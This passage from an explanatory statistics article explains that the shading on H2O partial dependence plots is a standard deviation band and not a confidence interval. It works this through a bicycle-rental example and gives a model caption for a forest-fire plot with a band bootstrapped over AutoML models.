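H2O's own guide does not explain the shading. Stata's manual calls it a standard deviation band, calculated from the predictions that are averaged at each feature value. CoCalc's *h2o explainers*, separate code that plots H2O's results, also shades one standard deviation on each side of the curve. The shading therefore shows how much one model's predictions differ between rows when every row has the same value of the plotted feature.

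In the bicycle example with 400 days, three-quarters of them dry, the predictions at 25° average 300 with a standard deviation of about 87. The shading would run from 213 to 387, while the 95% confidence interval for this model's average runs from about 291 to 309. At 10° the shading would run from 145 to 215, so the two shaded ranges just overlap. A reader who mistook them for confidence intervals might doubt that temperature matters, even though the model predicts more rentals at 25° than at 10° for every day in the data.

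Collecting more days of data would narrow the confidence interval but not the shading. The shading isn't a forecast range either, because it leaves out how much actual rentals differ from the predictions.

### A model caption

A caption that explains where the band came from can prevent many of these mistakes. The caption below is for the forest-fire plot. For the anxiety plot, it would instead say that the respondents varied between 100 forests while the type of model stayed the same.

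> The solid line shows the predicted area burned at each temperature, averaged over 21 models. The dashed line is the curve of the model with the lowest error. We trained 22 models with H2O AutoML, varying the type of model and its settings, and kept the 21 whose typical error on test data was within 5% of the lowest error, 112.5 hectares. To make the band, we drew 21 models at random from those we kept, allowing repeats, and averaged their curves. We did this many times, and the band contains the middle 95% of those averages at each temperature. It shows how much the average line depends on which of the 21 models we include, and many of the individual curves lie outside it. We used the same training fires, test fires and list of features throughout, so the band does not show how the curves would change with data on other fires. It also does not predict the size of a fire or give a range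 that has a 95% chance of containing the true curve. The plot does not show what would happen if only the temperature changed.
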